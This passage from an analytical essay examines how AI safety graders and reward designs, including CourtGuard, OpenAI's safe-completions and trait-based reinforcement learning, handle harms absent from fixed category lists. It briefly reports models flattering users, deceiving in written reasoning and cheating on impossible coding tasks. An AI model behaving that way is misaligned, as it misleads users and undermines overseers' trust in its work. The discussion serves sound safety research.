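The team tested CourtGuard on a new policy by giving it rules for Wikipedia edits, without retraining it. It correctly judged whether an edit was vandalism in 90 of 100 cases, half of which were vandalism. On eight safety benchmarks, it averaged about 86% accuracy, the same as WildGuard, a guard model with fixed categories. On BeaverTails, it scored 59% to 75%, depending on the setup, while WildGuard scored 80%.

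These results are good evidence that a grader can follow a new rule, but weaker evidence that it can recognise a harm no rule mentions. The practical scale might catch such a harm, because it measures whether the answer could lead to real damage. But an answer that breaks no rule scores 1 on the first scale, so its total can't exceed 4 and the verdict is borderline at worst. The debaters may also appeal to general ethical principles, which could raise the first score. A developer who wanted the leaky login page penalised more heavily would still do best to add a sentence about insecure code to the policy.

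Using such a grader as the cost model would be slower than using a single network, because two rounds of debate and a verdict take five language model calls per answer. The third round of Safe RLHF produced about 44,000 answers, so grading them all would take about 220,000 calls. The developers could instead have the grader relabel a smaller set of answers and train an ordinary cost model on those.

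A model that proposes names for missing categories could give policy writers ideas, but ProGuard scored 5 to 33 out of 100 on that task, which is too low to let it change a list without human review.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a method called safe-completions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a replacement for training a model to either comply or refuse. One reward model scores how well an answer follows the content policy, from 0 for a serious violation to 1 for full compliance. Another scores helpfulness on the same scale. The final reward is the product of the two scores, so an answer that seriously violates the policy gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is.

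Multiplying the scores prevents a safe answer to one prompt from offsetting an unsafe answer to another, which an average limit allows. But the method still depends on a list, because every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has its own written rules. If no rule forbids flattery, a flattering answer gets a safety score of 1.

The helpfulness score offers some protection because it includes what Yuan and colleagues call indirect helpfulness, or how well an answer supports the user's underlying well-being and goals. The kind reply to the man would score well on this, and flattery would score badly. But an answer can get a high score for either direct or indirect helpfulness, so one that gives users what they ask for can score well even if it is bad for them. The leaky login page, for example, would probably get a nearly perfect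 score.

The method worked well on the harms that the policies cover. In a controlled comparison on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, a model trained with safe-completions was safer than one trained to refuse. The two were about equally safe on benign and malicious prompts. GPT-5 was safer than the older o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones, although these models also differ in many other ways.

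Yuan and colleagues also had people compare pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing the policy, with three to five reviewers for each pair. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completions model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's, and its share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower. The reviewers could object to harms that the policy leaves out, but all the prompts concerned illicit behaviour, so they saw few conversations in which such harms were likely to appear.

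Another grader in the same study could help find gaps. It is a language model that rates how severe and how likely the harm from an answer is, without seeing the policy. The main results use it only for answers that already count as unsafe. Developers could run it on answers labelled safe and review those it rates most dangerous.

### Rewarding good traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose 15 desirable traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and avoiding unnecessary risk. A language model wrote realistic conversations that test these traits in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, with specific criteria for a good answer to each. The team replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and compared the result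 with a model that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

| Trait conversations in training | Tests | Better than baseline | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | 53 evaluations built independently of the training data | 44 | 30 | 3 |
| Health only | 19 evaluations outside health | 17 | 14 | 1 |

The second row is more relevant to missing categories. Training on health conversations made the model less likely to deceive in its written reasoning and less likely to cheat on impossible coding tasks, where its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Training without any health or science conversations still improved the model's results on health and mental-health evaluations.

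The model trained on all domains also improved on two harms missing from the BeaverTails list. Its score for handling emotional reliance rose from 0.825 to a perfect 1.000, and it did better on a test of sycophancy. Some of the training conversations were about health, so the improvement on emotional reliance may not be entirely a transfer to a new area.

As a further control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness instead of the traits. It did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, while the model trained with trait rewards improved significantly on seven. This fits the argument that new red-teaming prompts help only if the standard for judging the answers changes too.

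In Safe RLHF, rewards for good traits would act through the reward model. Suppose they lowered the reward for flattering the man from 2.5 to 1 and left the kind reply at 2. The kind reply would then have a higher reward and a lower cost than flattery, so flattery would not be the better choice at any value of the multiplier, even if the cost model still scored it as safe. With a limit of −3, the best policy would give the kind reply seven times out of eight and threats otherwise. The average true harm would be 0.625, the same as when flattery wasn't available.

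There are good reasons to be cautious about these results, since the baseline was a recent OpenAI model in a large training run, far more capable than Alpaca-7B, and many of the evaluations are internal to OpenAI. The evaluations also cover only harms that someone has already thought to measure. Across a range of OpenAI models, the average correlation between two alignment evaluations was 0.107, so a model that does well on one may do badly on another. The 15 traits are also a list, and in a post about the paper Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026) say that they don't settle which values AI should have. A list of virtues may still cover more than a list of harms of the same length, because an answer can fail to be truthful in ways that nobody has named.

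### Agreement or coverage?

Ji and colleagues adopted the fixed list after open-ended judgments failed, and agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%. Asking annotators to look beyond the list loses some of that gain.

The table gives a rough estimate of how common unlisted harms must be before open-ended judgments produce fewer wrong labels overall than the list does. By the earlier estimate, each annotator follows the list's rules about 90% of the time, and so wrongly labels about 90% of unlisted harms safe. The calculation assumes that open-ended judgments would lower agreement on the safety label from 82% to 67%, so that each annotator is right 79% of the time, including on unlisted harms. It also assumes that the majority decides each label and that annotators make mistakes independently.

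| Annotators per answer | Wrong labels with the list, apart from unlisted harms | Wrong labels with open-ended judging | Share of answers with unlisted harm needed to favour open-ended judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 21% | 14% |
| 3 | 3% | 11% | 9% |
| 5 | 1% | 7% | 6% |

The BeaverTails questions mostly came from people trying to provoke familiar kinds of misconduct, so unlisted harms probably made up less than 6% of the answers. Ji and colleagues therefore made a sensible choice for their data. The same choice could be less sensible for conversations with ordinary users, where bad advice, flattery and faulty code are likely to be more common than requests for help with crime.

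Comparing the number of errors also understates the benefit of covering more harms. The list causes mistakes on the same few harms every time, so the cost model learns to repeat them, whereas mistakes from open-ended judging are spread across all kinds of answers and partly cancel out. But annotators with similar backgrounds tend to make the same mistakes, and extra annotators would then help less than the table suggests.

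Developers could keep the category questions as the source of the safety label and add one open question at the end, asking whether the answer would harm someone in a way the list doesn't mention. If several annotators flagged a question-answer pair, it would lose its safe label and go to a reviewer with relevant expertise, who could propose a new category. The open question would reduce agreement between annotators only a little, because one annotator's opinion wouldn't change a label. It would work for harms that a careful reader can see, but the leaky login page would still need a reviewer who tests the code.
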